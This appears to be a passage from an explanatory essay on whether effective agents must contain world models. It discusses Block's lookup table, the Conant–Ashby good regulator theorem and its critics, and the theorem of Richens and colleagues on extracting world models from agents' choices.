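Another reply to Block is that the intelligence we see belongs to the table's maker. Someone had to write the sensible answers, and the judge is in effect corresponding with that person. This argument fits the weaker claim that effectiveness requires an intellect somewhere, though not necessarily in the effective thing. It works well for a table that people wrote by hand.

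The reply works less well for tablebases. Their programmers didn't know the best moves, but wrote programs that start from every possible checkmate and work backwards. These programs found many moves that no one had thought of. The programmers' intelligence explains why the tablebase exists, but they didn't come up with each good move the way a letter-writer comes up with each sentence. A table could also come about by chance, though this is absurdly unlikely, and it would do just as well in conversation as one that somebody wrote. So a maker can explain how a table got the right entries, but the table doesn't need a maker to succeed once it has them.

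### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Even if success isn't the same as intelligence, it might require something similar, such as a model of the world. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If the title were right in any strong sense, even a thermostat would have to represent the world.

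The theorem itself is more modest. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, Conant and Ashby considered regulators that make the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy is the number of bits of uncertainty about which outcome will occur. Among these regulators they picked the simplest, and they proved that there is a function h from the system's states to the regulator's actions:

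regulator's action = h(state of the system)

Suppose a caretaker has to keep a room at a steady temperature when it may be freezing, mild or hot outdoors. The best simple policy might be to turn the heater to high when it is freezing, to low when it is mild, and off when it is hot. The setting then corresponds to the weather, and Conant and Ashby would call the policy a model of it. If the room is instead in a deep cellar that the weather doesn't affect, the simplest policy is to leave the heater alone. This also satisfies their theorem, but the "model" now assigns the same action to every state of the weather. By that standard, anything that never responds to the weather, such as a brick, is a model of it.

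Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) say in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that the regulator always does the same thing in the same state, which is poor evidence that it has a model of anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that Conant and Ashby didn't prove the claim in their title, since the theorem covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. "Good" is also misleading. A heater that held a room at exactly 45°C would have an outcome with zero entropy, but the people in the room wouldn't call it effective.

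Virgo and colleagues prove their own theorem, which does apply to every good regulator, but it uses a different definition of a model, and the model may be trivial. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) explains that the model in this theorem is an outside observer's interpretation of the regulator as if it had beliefs that it updated, and is not intrinsic to the regulator. The result is therefore related to Dennett's intentional stance.

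Readers can take Conant and Ashby's title literally without concluding much about minds. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, but points out that no one thinks this makes it conscious.

### How an agent's choices reveal a model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. He thought an agent that keeps sensing and reacting could behave intelligently without any inner representation of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues set out to prove that agents that are good at enough different things must have such a representation.

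Researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and colleagues mean something precise. Let P be the probability that a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to a certain next state. A world model is an estimate of P, with a limited error, for every combination of state, action and next state. Their theorem has three main conditions:

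- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, it has at least two actions, and the probabilities never change.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It may also be a choice between sequences, any of which will do.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. If δ is 0, the agent is perfect.

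If an agent meets these conditions and always makes the same choice in the same situation, an observer can work out an estimate of P from its choices alone. The error is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 1/2 and a perfect agent can handle goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. With 5,001 steps it is within 0.01. Even if an agent is only a hundredth as likely to succeed as a perfect agent on goals of up to 5,001 steps, the estimate is still within 0.1. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. When P is 0.001 and a perfect agent handles 51 steps, the error could be about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned very little about such events.

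To extract the estimate, the observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot lives in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts, and the observer doesn't know this figure. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

1. Press the green button, then try the door ten times and have it open at most r times.
2. Press the red button, then try the door ten times and have it open more than r times.

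The robot can't make the door less sticky, so it can only choose the likelier bet. If r is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, and a perfect robot presses the red button. If r is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, and the robot presses the green one. The observer tries every value of r, sees the robot switch at 7, and concludes that the door opens about seven times in ten. The estimate would be more precise with a hundred attempts instead of ten. An imperfect robot might switch slightly too early or too late, which would make the estimate less accurate. Repeating this for every state and action produces a complete world model.

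Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on different amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the third condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided they are more than half as likely to succeed as a perfect agent. It also shows that for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

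His most surprising extension covers agents that can't see which state they are in. Even if every state looks the same, an agent that does nearly as well as possible at these goals must choose its bets as if it knew the probabilities. After choosing, it can do no better than wander at random until it happens to pass through the right states, and it may achieve its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes admits this is strange. It happens because the goals refer to the real states of the world. If they referred only to the agent's observations, the agent might not need to know anything about the world behind them.

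### Why breadth and depth matter

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues proved that it can't be extended to them. Suppose a robot's only goal is to get through a door on its next move, and it can try the left door or the right one. It needs to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely. The doors might open 90% and 80% of the time, or 9% and 8%, and the left door would be the better choice in both cases. An observer therefore can't recover the probabilities from the robot's choices, even if the robot always picks the better door.

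An agent doesn't need a model to reach a single long goal either. A robot that only has to get from the hall to the kitchen can store a list of turns, which may contain nothing about the rest of the building. The robot in the theorem can't rely on one list, because the observer may give it any of a large set of goals, and the best first move depends on how likely each sequence of events is. It therefore has to be good at many goals (breadth), some of which must have several steps (depth).

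The theorem doesn't require the robot to have a goal of its own. Someone else gives it each goal, as the evaluator does in Legg and Hutter's measure, and the proof doesn't depend on whether the robot wants to achieve it. Conversely, a door spring or a heat-seeking missile may have a goal by some of the behavioural definitions, but it pursues only one, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a model of the world.

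Containing a world model is also not enough for intellect. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains a world model. They make no claim about whether the agent uses the model to plan or what it knows about its surroundings. A machine like Block's, with a table listing a good action for every goal and every history, would satisfy the theorem, so an observer could extract an accurate world model from it. But the machine would only look up its next action, without predicting anything.

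Real agents can't store a table of that size, so one that copes with many long goals has probably learned something more compact. Mice and *E. coli* both look for something to eat or drink, but the mice that learned one new layout of rewards after another come much closer to the theorem's conditions. They had to deal with many sequences of goals, whereas *E. coli* doesn't need to predict where several steps will take it.
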